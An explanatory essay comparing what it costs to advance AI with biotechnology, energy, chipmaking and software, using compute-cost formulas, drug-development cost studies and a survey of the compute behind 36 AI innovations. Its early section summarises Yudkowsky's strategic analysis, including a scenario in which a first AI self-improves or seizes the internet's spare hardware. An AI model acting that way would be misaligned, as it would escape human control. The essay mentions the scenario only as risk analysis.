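# Whether small teams can advance AI on their own, compared with capital-intensive physical technologies

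## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research builds computer systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. The best-known systems today are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Most of the work on them consists of writing and running code, so people often contrast AI with biotechnology, energy and manufacturing, where an idea needs laboratories, clinical trials, power stations or factories before anyone can use it. The claim is that in AI, a few people with computers could advance the whole field without large investment or anyone else's cooperation.

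If small teams can advance AI on their own, a dozen people could change what AI can do without any government's approval or any competitor's knowledge, and an agreement among the large companies to slow down would not cover them. If they can't, whoever controls the money and the computers has a say in how fast the field moves.

The idea that a small group could advance AI dates from the proposal that gave the field its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten researchers spend two months of a summer studying AI at Dartmouth College, and they expected a significant advance on at least one problem. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, quotes the proposal and objects mainly to its confidence, since the four had no experience from which to judge how hard the problem was. His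 chapter also contains an early statement of the strategic half of the claim, which concerns cooperation.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of very capable AI. He wrote the chapter for a volume on global catastrophes, and he wanted to know how anyone might prevent one that AI caused. Yudkowsky sorts the possible strategies by how many people have to go along with them:

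- A unanimous strategy needs everyone. One defector, or a small group of them, can wreck it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large existing group, such as a country's voters, its legislature or the member states of the United Nations. It survives a few holdouts.
- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to get a particular task done.

He considers unanimous strategies unworkable, though he notes that people still propose them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, given decades of effort, a receptive public and some luck. He ordinarily prefers local strategies. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard and changing world politics is possible, but he thinks raising the money is much easier. He uses the sum for comparison with political effort and doesn't present it as the budget of an actual project, so it isn't an estimate of what building an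 advanced AI costs.

According to Yudkowsky, whether a local strategy would be enough depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and many well-intentioned AIs can hold off a few hostile ones, then it is enough for most developers to behave well, and laws can help bring that about. Alternatively, the first AI to cross some threshold might determine the outcome for everyone, perhaps because it can improve itself faster and faster, or because it takes over the internet's spare hardware before any rival does. Yudkowsky calls this a first-mover effect. In that case, it would be enough for one project to build the first such AI with the right aims, however careless everyone else was. He sees no hope if any single AI could destroy humanity and no AI is strong enough to stop researchers from building more. He compares this last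 case to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up sooner or later.

Yudkowsky plans for the first-mover case because he thinks sharp jumps in machine intelligence are likely, though he admits he cannot calculate this from any confirmed theory. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead, and the two argued about it at length in late 2008.

The same classification applies to changing how fast a technology develops. Speeding up a desired technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one takes a majority, and stopping it altogether tends to take everyone. On this scheme, a lone developer has far more power to advance a technology than to hold others back.

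"Local" describes a project that needs no outside agreement, whatever its size, so a local AI project need not be cheap or have a small team. A hundred million dollars is a large sum for a handful of people. Yudkowsky sets AI apart from medicine, manufacturing and energy because intelligence produces such technologies in the first place, not because of what the research costs. He is closer to the popular claim on staffing. He doubts that large numbers of researchers and large amounts of money could solve the problem of making AI safe, and he worries that funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project would, early on, bring in more noise than signal.

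He also argues that more computing power lowers the amount of theoretical understanding someone needs to build an AI. He jokes that the IQ required to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. He therefore treats insight and computing power as partial substitutes. Much of the claim depends on how well each can replace the other, which is an empirical question.

### Three things a small team might do

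"Advancing AI" can mean inventing a method that others find worth adopting, building the most capable system in the world, or reproducing a capability that somebody else has already shown. A team might manage one of these and have no chance at another.

A new method may fit into a few equations or a page of code, and its inventors can often try it first on a handful of machines. Showing that it still helps in a very large model costs extra. Building the most capable system requires both good methods and the largest scale at which anyone is working, and that scale rises whenever a rival spends more. A team reproducing an existing result, by contrast, knows from the start that the goal is reachable. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) list some ways a follower learns from a leader: publications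 and rumours, data generated by the leading models, close study of how a model behaves, and the knowledge that something is possible.

The fact that a few people invented an important method does not show that a few people could overtake the large laboratories, unless the method is most of what a leading system needs. People who argue for the claim often overlook this difference between inventing a method and building a system. Cheap reproduction is also weak evidence about who leads, because it means that a capability will spread soon after someone has paid to produce it the first time.

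The word "small" also needs care, because it can mean few people, little money or no partners. A company with thirty employees may have a billion-dollar contract for computing, while a university department with hundreds of researchers may have very few chips. A tiny company is evidence that AI needs little investment only if it also spent little, and headcount is a poor guide to spending.

"Without partners" is also ambiguous. It can mean without anyone's agreement or without anyone's help. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese AI company MiniMax rents all of its research computing from cloud services. Such a company may need no one's permission to train a model but still depend on its suppliers for the computing.

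### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Training means setting these numbers.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a vast body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The resulting model continues text well and has learned a great deal of grammar, facts and habits of argument, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

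Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and a scoring procedure grades them, for example by running the model's code or checking its answer to a sum. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining does.

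The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produce the model a company releases. Before it, developers run experiments at various sizes to find out which ideas work, generate artificial text to train on, and train whole models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for less than half of the spending on research computing at all three companies they examined. They point out that people who discuss the cost of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) often mean only the final run. Even if correct, such a figure can be far below what it cost to develop the model.

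### Compute, FLOP and algorithmic progress

Compute means the computing work that goes into developing or running an AI system, and also the hardware that does the work. The work is measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A training run is measured in total FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP because it is often abbreviated FLOPS.

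By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

Better methods can reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. This is called algorithmic progress. A method that needs only a quarter of the operations is as useful for that purpose as four times the hardware. In principle, a clever small team could make up for a small budget this way. But a richer developer that learns of the method can use it too, and may put the saved operations toward training a stronger model.

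### From operations to dollars

To turn a count of operations into money, Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3600) × price per GPU-hour

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training. Its peak speed is how fast it could compute if it never had to wait. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real training run achieves, which is below one because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The 3600 converts work per second into work per hour. The product of the terms in brackets is the useful work one chip does in an hour.

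Denain and Wu assume the Nvidia H800 chip, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 1.12 million GPU-hours, which is 47 days on a thousand chips or 128 years on one. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $2.2 million.

Neither the utilisation nor the price is certain. For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning Denain and Wu take utilisation to lie mostly between 15% and 35%, and the hourly price between $1.50 and $3.00. The same run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs, in millions of dollars:

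| Utilisation | $1.50 per hour | $2.00 per hour | $3.00 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 35% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The most expensive combination costs nearly five times as much as the cheapest, for the same model and the same number of operations. The true cost could fall outside these two estimates, because Denain and Wu treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of plausible values.

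Reinforcement learning widens the range of cost estimates. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and they do not explain the discrepancy. At $2 an hour, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $11 million at 5% utilisation and about $56 million at 1%. Some developers lower the cost by training with shorter, less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. For the one model in their sample trained this way, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would reduce the cost in the original example to about $1.5 million.

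The formula covers only computing, so salaries and data purchases are extra. The cost of experiments also has to be estimated separately, and it is harder to estimate. Failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs leave the chips idle for more of the time, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training. A team that rents computing can start without its own data centre only because another company has paid for one, and the hourly price has to cover that company's chips, building and electricity.

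At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, Yudkowsky's $100 million would buy about 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 45 times as much as the run in the example used, if all the money went to computing for one successful run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

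## Why biotechnology, energy and manufacturing need large investment

The claim about AI is partly a claim about everything else, since it assumes that a few people could not advance medicine, power generation or manufacturing in the same way. These fields are expensive for different reasons. Drug companies spend most of their money finding out whether a drug works, while utilities spend theirs on building a reactor that engineers already know will work. Four quantities cover most of the differences:

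- The cost of one trial is what someone has to spend to learn whether an idea is good enough to continue with.
- The time per trial is how long they wait for the answer.
- The smallest plant that works is the least equipment that can make the product at a price and quality that buyers accept.
- The cost of copying is what a second producer pays to match a success that already exists.

A small team can invent things in a field where trials are cheap and quick, even if a production plant costs billions. To supply the product, the team also needs the plant. When inventions are cheap to copy, followers benefit, and inventors gain less from going first unless patents or secrecy protect them.

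The cost of a trial also affects which ideas anyone tries at all. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue that investors can learn what a new technology is worth only by paying for it in steps, giving up when a step goes badly. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, turn this into a small model. An investor pays X for a first trial, which goes well with probability p₁. The investor then pays Y to finish the project, which succeeds with probability p₂ and is worth V if it does. The first trial is worth its price only if

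p₁ > X ÷ (p₂ × V − Y)

In the paper's example, V is $100 million, p₂ is 40% and Y is $10 million, so the term in brackets is $30 million. If the first trial costs $4 million, the investor needs at least a 13.3% chance that it will go well. If it costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough. Halving the cost of the trial therefore halves the chance of success needed to justify it. The model sets interest to zero, so a result in ten years is worth as much as one next week. In practice, slow trials need a higher chance of success.

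### Biotechnology

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective, mostly with evidence from trials on people. Wouters, McKee and Luyten describe the usual three phases in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*. Phase 1 tests safety in up to about 100 healthy volunteers and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients and takes from several months to two years. Phase 3 confirms the result in up to several thousand patients over one to four years. Together, the three phases can take more than six years, following laboratory and animal studies.

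At the success rates that Wouters and colleagues use, only 13.8% of drugs that enter phase 1 trials eventually win approval, so a developer needs about seven candidates for each approved drug. For cancer drugs the rate is 3.4%, so a developer needs about 29.

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) compared the research budgets of 268 drug developers with the number of patients in their trials. Each additional month of one patient's participation was associated with about $6,475 of extra spending. At that rate, a phase 1 trial with 100 volunteers for three months costs about $2 million, and a phase 3 trial that follows 3,000 patients for a year costs about $233 million. These figures are rough because trials differ a great deal and the rate reflects the whole research budget, including laboratories and overheads.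 But they suggest why a start-up can often pay for a phase 1 trial but rarely for a phase 3 trial.

Small developers also pay more for the same evidence. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate that a patient-month costs about $11,400 for the smallest fifth of firms and $6,300 for the largest fifth. In 2019, the twenty biggest spenders accounted for 74% of the research spending in the sample.

#### What an approved drug costs

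DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, made the best-known estimate of the full cost of developing a new drug, using data on 106 drugs from ten companies. The companies spent an average of $1,395 million per approved drug, including spending on drugs that failed. DiMasi and colleagues then added the cost of capital, because investors could have earned a return elsewhere while their money was tied up. They used a rate of 10.5% a year above inflation, at which a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71. This brought the total to $2,558 million per approved drug.

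Wouters and colleagues used the same 10.5% and estimated an average of $1,559 million. Much of the gap comes from whose spending they measured. DiMasi and colleagues relied on confidential figures volunteered by large firms, which outsiders cannot check. Wouters and colleagues used the reports that companies listed in the United States must file with financial regulators. These reports had usable figures for only 63 of the 355 drugs the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from smaller firms, which may run cheaper trials. DiMasi and colleagues also assumed that more drugs fail, and they attributed 42.9% of the total cost to work done before human trials. Public filings often miss part of that early work, since some companies start recording a drug's costs only when it is nearly ready for phase 1. The lower estimate therefore probably leaves out some laboratory research, while the higher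 one may reflect only large companies' spending.

The median estimate by Wouters and colleagues of the cost of bringing a drug to market is now $1,142 million, corrected from $985 million. *Error in Data in Study of Estimated Cost of Bringing a Drug* (2022), a correction notice in *JAMA*, attributes the change to corrections in one of the studies that had supplied the success rates. Some reviews, including *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*, give the outdated figure.

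Much of the cost of developing a drug comes from failures and from capital tied up during development. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of developing a successful drug at $173 million. Including failures raises that to $516 million, and also including the cost of capital raises it to $879 million.

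| Estimate | Drugs studied | Median, $ million | Mean, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 | not given | 2,558 (2013 dollars) |
| Wouters and colleagues, corrected | 63 | 1,142 | 1,559 (2018 dollars) |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | approvals from 2000 to 2018 | not given | 879 (2018 dollars) |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 | 708 | 1,310 (2019 dollars) |

A few very expensive drugs raise the mean cost estimates. When Mulcahy and colleagues left out two of their 38 drugs, the mean fell from $1.31 billion to $950 million. They also found a median direct cost of $150 million, excluding the costs of failures and capital. A team whose first drug succeeds might spend about that much, but nobody can predict which team that will be, so investors also have to fund teams whose drugs fail.

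#### Falling output per dollar

Drug companies have had to spend more and more on each new drug for several decades. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years. Analysts call this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. DiMasi and colleagues found that the cost per drug had risen by 8.5% a year above inflation since their previous study, a rate that doubles the cost every eight and a half years. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed the published estimates in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* and also concluded that costs had risen.

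During the same decades, sequencing DNA and screening chemical compounds became far cheaper, so the price of laboratory work cannot have been the main limit on how many drugs reached patients. Mulcahy and colleagues found little change in the real cost of a patient-month between 2014 and 2019. This may mean the increase had slowed by then, but six years is a short period, and a drug can also become more expensive because it needs more patients.

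#### Copying a drug, and who pays for the science

A pill is cheap to copy because a generic manufacturer does not have to repeat the large trials. It has to show that its version delivers the same substance to the body in the same way, which typically costs a few million dollars. Copies of drugs made in living cells often cost $100 million or more to develop. Patents keep competitors out for years in both cases, because otherwise few companies would pay for the trials.

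Small drug companies also build on research that others have paid for. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2025) traces $187 billion in funding from the US National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, to 354 of the 356 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2019. Basic research on the biological targets of these drugs cost an average of $1,345 million per target, while applied research on the products cost $52 million per drug. A start-up that brings a drug into trials with ten employees may be relying on earlier work by thousands of scientists.

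### Energy

#### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power has no equivalent of a two-million-dollar phase 1 trial, because small research reactors cannot show whether a full-size power station can be built on budget. The most recent large example in the United States is the Vogtle power station in Georgia. Its owners expected to add two reactors of about 1,100 megawatts each for about $14 billion and to start them in 2016 and 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of more than $30 billion, or over $13,000 per kilowatt. Westinghouse, which designed them, went bankrupt in 2017 after heavy losses at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina. The owners of the South Carolina project abandoned it after spending about $9 billion.

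By early 2019, four reactors of the same design were running in China, so the design worked. A utility that builds another can use what was learned to avoid some mistakes, but it still has to pay for the labour and for almost as much concrete and steel.

Several companies are trying to reduce the minimum size of a useful plant. NuScale, an American reactor designer, planned a 462-megawatt station of six small reactors for a group of utilities in Utah and neighbouring states. In 2023 the station's estimated cost reached $9.3 billion, and the partners cancelled the project.

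#### Fusion

Even an experimental fusion reactor costs more than most countries can afford. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building one, ITER, in southern France to test whether a large fusion plasma can release ten times the power that heats it. ITER will not generate electricity. When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion. Estimates now exceed €20 billion, though nobody knows the exact sum because members contribute parts as well as money. In 2024 the project moved the start of research operations to 2034 and the first experiments with its full fusion fuel to 2039.

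Private fusion companies hope to get an answer sooner by using smaller machines with stronger magnets. They have reduced the cost of a trial, but only from tens of billions of dollars to billions. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, had raised almost $3 billion by 2025 and had not yet finished its demonstration machine.

#### Solar power

The price of solar panels per watt fell by more than 99% between the mid-1970s and about 2020, while nuclear reactors did not become cheap in the same way. Each doubling of the total number of panels ever produced cut the price by about a fifth. At that rate, a 99% fall takes between 20 and 21 doublings, or a more than millionfold increase in total production. Panels are small and identical, so manufacturers could test a change on a production line and apply it to the next batch, whereas reactor builders get such a chance perhaps once a decade.

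Mass production made solar power cheap, but it also made it difficult for new companies to enter the market. In *Venture Capital and Cleantech*, Gaddy, Sivaram and O’Sullivan (2016) studied Silicon Valley investors' attempt to finance clean energy the way they financed software. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, expect most of them to fail and hope that one or two will earn enough to cover the losses. They put over $25 billion into clean energy from 2006 to 2011 and lost more than half of it.

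Gaddy and colleagues used public records to follow companies whose first major funding round, the A-round, took place in those years. They counted what these early investors got back by the end of 2014, and did the same for medical and software companies. Clean energy companies raised similar amounts at similar ages, but more than 90% of those funded after 2007 failed to return even the money that the first investors had put in. Results depended heavily on what a company made:

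- Software for managing energy returned about $3.50 for each dollar invested.
- Companies that financed and installed proven technology returned about 25 cents.
- New materials, chemicals and processes returned about 17 cents.
- Companies that combined existing hardware in new ways returned 5 cents.

Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole, which were among the failures, made thin solar films from copper, indium, gallium and selenium instead of silicon. The films were expected to be light and cheap to process. But silicon manufacturers were already producing on a much larger scale, with techniques from the chip industry, and the start-ups had to build factories while they were still developing the technology. Gaddy and colleagues calculate that investors in such companies could spend hundreds of millions of dollars before they learned whether the idea had a chance, about ten times as much as for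 a comparable software company.

The years Gaddy and colleagues studied were bad for clean energy. Credit became scarce in 2008, natural gas became cheap and Chinese factories greatly increased the supply of solar panels. These conditions can't fully explain the results, since energy software companies did well in the same years, but the average for those companies depended heavily on a few successes such as Nest, a thermostat company that Google bought for $3.2 billion. The data are also incomplete. Gaddy and colleagues had to assume that early investors owned 12% of each company when it was sold, and they treated a company as worthless if it had not been sold or gone public and had raised no money for three years. Tesla is not in the sample because it raised its A-round in 2004.

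Medical start-ups also need expensive equipment and large-scale production, yet they did better than clean-energy start-ups. Gaddy and colleagues think this was because they had more willing buyers. Of the medical start-ups, 6% found an acquirer on good terms, against fewer than 4% in clean energy. Large drug companies often buy a small firm after a promising trial and pay for the remaining trials, while utilities and oil companies rarely bought risky energy start-ups. A small team can therefore work in an expensive field if a richer company is willing to take over when the costs rise. Drug developers can also draw on a good deal of early-stage money, and *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts venture investment in pharmaceuticals at about $24 billion worldwide in 2024.

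### Manufacturing

A family can afford some machine shops, but a factory that makes the most advanced computer chips costs about $20 billion. People usually compare AI with these chip factories, partly because AI developers depend on the chips. In 2020, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, announced its first factory in Arizona with a budget of $12 billion. By 2025 it had expanded the plan to six factories and supporting sites for $165 billion. Construction of the first factory started in 2021, and volume production began in late 2024.

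Most of the money for a chip factory goes into machines. Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, for well over $100 million each. A factory half the size would still need one of nearly every type of machine and would spread their cost over fewer chips. Production is also slow. A silicon wafer goes through around a thousand steps over about three months, so engineers who change an early step may wait weeks to see the effect on a working chip.

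Copying a leading chipmaker's manufacturing process is difficult even for rich competitors. Taking a finished chip apart and studying it under a microscope reveals its layout, but not the temperatures, timings and cleaning routines that make most chips on a wafer work. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips near the leading edge in volume, and both Samsung and Intel have spent tens of billions of dollars trying to catch up with TSMC.

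Designing chips takes far less capital than making them. TSMC began in 1987 as a contract manufacturer, which let engineers start chip companies without owning a production line. The factory is still just as expensive, but many customers share its cost. Three people founded Nvidia in 1993 without a factory, and other firms still make its chips. University groups can get a test chip for tens of thousands of dollars by sharing a wafer with other customers on an older production line.

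### The Manhattan Project

People who discuss crash programmes in AI often compare them with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 (more than $30 billion in today's money) and employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

Physicists had described the main idea behind the atomic bomb, a chain reaction, before the Manhattan Project started. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4% of the project's spending. More than 80% went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium. Nobody knew which method of separating uranium would work best, so the army built plants for several at once.

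The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949, with the help of a design that spies had stolen from Los Alamos. The design saved Soviet physicists time, but the state still had to mine uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium on an industrial scale, with a great deal of forced labour.

If the hard part of building a powerful AI is the insight, a developer resembles the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos, which had a modest budget and a few thousand staff. If developers also need huge amounts of computing, they have to buy or rent the equivalent of the project's industrial plants at Oak Ridge as well.

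### Cheap inventions in expensive fields

Some of the most important recent inventions in biotechnology and energy came from small groups. In 2012 a paper with six authors, led by Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, showed that scientists could direct a bacterial protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. The method, CRISPR gene editing, spread through biology laboratories within months because researchers could buy the materials cheaply and try it themselves. Ewens and colleagues mention CRISPR as one reason biotechnology companies later became cheaper to start.

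The first treatment based on CRISPR, Casgevy, reached patients with sickle cell disease about eleven years later. Its effect was so large that regulators in Britain and the United States approved it in late 2023 after trials in a few dozen patients, far fewer than a typical phase 3 trial needs. It was still expensive to develop. In 2021 Vertex, a large drug company, paid its smaller partner CRISPR Therapeutics $900 million for a bigger share of the treatment. For each dose, technicians collect the patient's own cells, edit them and return them after chemotherapy. The list price in the United States is $2.2 million.

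In 2009, four researchers in Japan reported the first solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals that manufacturers can deposit from a liquid. The cells turned 3.8% of the light that hit them into electricity, and by the mid-2020s laboratories had passed 26%. Many groups could work on them because a test cell smaller than a fingernail takes little equipment and a few days to make. But buyers want panels that last for 25 years, and perovskites tend to break down in heat and moisture. Oxford PV, a company that physicists at Oxford University started in 2010, did not make its first commercial sale until 2024.

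These cases show that a few people can invent something important outside software too. But in both fields, a good laboratory result led to a decade of work on safety, durability or production that cost far more than the discovery.

### Ordinary software

Ordinary software, such as a web shop or a file-sharing service, best fits the idea that a few people with computers can do anything. But in the 1990s even an internet start-up had to buy expensive servers, storage and networking gear before it had any customers, with enough spare capacity in case the product became popular. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing by the hour. According to the investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Ewens and colleagues, start-ups came to pay between a hundredth and a thousandth of the old price for each unit of computing.

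Ewens and colleagues measured how this affected the money that start-ups raised, using records of 8,961 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010. Eight industries, including software, retail and media, could easily move their operations to rented computers. The rest, such as biopharmaceuticals, energy and semiconductors, gained little from them. The researchers compared how funding changed after 2005 in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. If a recession or a change in investors' mood affects both groups equally, it cancels out.

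First funding rounds in the industries that benefited fell by 15% to 27% relative to the others, or by about $670,000 to $1.3 million. These figures imply that the average first round had been $4 million to $5 million. Investors also backed over 700 companies a year in these industries, up from about 375. They chose younger and less experienced founders, took fewer board seats and abandoned more of the companies after the first round. The companies that did get a second round rose more in value than before, as the model predicts when investors start to fund ideas with a smaller chance of a large success.

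Three years after the first funding round, the two groups no longer differed in total funding raised. Renting computers made it cheaper to find out whether a company would work, but it didn't make a large company cheaper to run. Dropbox, a file-storage company, started on Amazon's computers in 2007 and moved to its own once it was big enough to save money that way.

The effect on companies that moved to the cloud was probably larger than the estimate, because some start-ups in the eight industries had little use for rented computers. Other things were also changing around 2006, but Ewens and colleagues got similar results when they left out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture capital, and when they left out companies that made mobile apps. They acknowledge that free software tools may have contributed. Two of the three authors advise and invest in a venture capital firm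 that supplied some of the data. The study covers only companies that attracted venture capital, so it excludes programmers who needed no investors.

The physical industries in the comparison kept their funding, and the number of new companies in them rose from about 350 to 450 a year. Software grew faster because more of its ideas had become cheap enough to test. Paul Graham, a founder of the start-up investment programme Y Combinator, said in 2008 that it had funded no biotechnology companies because they were still expensive to start.

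### The fields compared

The entries in the table are approximate because costs vary widely within each field. The cost of copying is for cases where the copier knows the product works and no patent prevents copying it.

| Field | Cost of one trial | Time per trial | Smallest plant that works | Cost of copying a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | About $2 million for a small phase 1 trial, hundreds of millions for a large phase 3 trial | Months to four years per phase | Often a contract manufacturer's production line; more for drugs made in living cells | A few million dollars for a pill, $100 million or more for many drugs made in living cells |
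| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars for a full-size reactor | A decade or more | One power station, at several billion dollars or more | Nearly the full price again |
| Fusion | Billions of dollars for a private machine, over €20 billion for ITER | Years to decades | Unknown, because no fusion power station exists | Unknown |
| Solar cells | Little for a laboratory cell, hundreds of millions of dollars for a new production process | Days for a cell, years to test its durability | A factory large enough to compete with existing silicon producers | The price of a similar factory |
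| Leading-edge chips | Tens of thousands of dollars for a shared test chip on an older line, billions for a new manufacturing process | Months for a chip, years for a process | About $20 billion | Tens of billions of dollars, with no guarantee of success |
| Ordinary software | From almost nothing to a few million dollars | Days to months | A laptop and rented computers | Almost nothing for the program itself, more to write an equivalent and win its users |

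## What it costs to invent an algorithm and to show that it works at scale

Testing a new AI method usually costs far less than a drug trial and can take days rather than years, much like testing ordinary software. It is less clear how well results from a cheap test on a small model predict results on a model thousands of times larger.

### The computing behind 36 innovations

Peter Barnett, who works at the same institute as Yudkowsky, went through the research papers behind Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are well documented and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements to pretraining that the two developers used. Barnett chose methods that these serious developers had adopted, whether or not other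 researchers cited them much.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took. He counted every model the researchers trained, including versions with one part removed to test whether it mattered. He also recorded the combined speed of their hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The two figures can be very different. For example, testing a new way to split a model across a thousand chips may take only a few minutes of computing, but it requires all thousand chips.

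The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 and trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The machine's peak speed was 85 TFLOP/s, less than a tenth of the roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s that Barnett counts for a single H100, a newer Nvidia chip. At the $2 an hour and 25% utilisation assumed earlier, the same number of operations would now take about 45 GPU-hours and cost $90. Across the combinations of price and utilisation in the earlier table, the cost would range from $48 to $225.

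The costs below rest on the same assumptions about current prices, so they aren't what the researchers paid at the time.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Hardware, in H100s | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | $40 |
| Transformer (2017) | Lets the model compare each token directly with others | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | $90 |
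| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the model in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | $310 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides training data structures among chips instead of copying them to each | Negligible | 50 | Not estimated |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes the Transformer's comparisons with less traffic to slow memory | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance the size of a model against the amount of text | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not known | $236,000 |
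| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10²³ | Not known | $865,000 |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Eight of these nine perform the same calculation more efficiently and give a mathematically identical answer, so nobody has to train a whole model to check that quality has held up. The inventors still needed hardware, though. The ZeRO experiments ran on the equivalent of 50 H100s, and the experiments for one method of splitting up a model ran on the equivalent of about 480. Half of the other 27 innovations took no more than 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $6,200 of computing.

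Some of the teams were tiny. Noam Shazeer wrote the SwiGLU paper alone, and his experiments would cost about $1,250. SwiGLU changes the functions inside a Transformer, and both companies' later models build on it or use something similar. The AdamW and RMSNorm papers had two authors each. Shazeer worked at Google, though, and Barnett attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry and only seven to universities. Universities' true share may be higher, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues (DeepSeek produced five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3). Even so, companies produced many of the innovations that a university could have afforded.

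#### How much a small budget would have allowed

Barnett used the list to estimate how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap, a legal limit on the operations or hardware a researcher may use. Capping each innovation at the training compute of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them. That cap is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or $4,500 at the same price. Limiting each researcher to eight H100s would also have ruled out only about half.

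The same numbers apply to a small team that has little money but faces no cap. One server with eight modern chips could have run the published experiments for about half of the methods that Meta and DeepSeek adopted. A team willing to wait could run larger experiments, since a hardware limit restricts speed and not the total amount of work. At 25% utilisation, eight H100s complete 10²² FLOP in about two months, though 10²³ would take 19 months. Barnett points out that researchers on a tight budget would also run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

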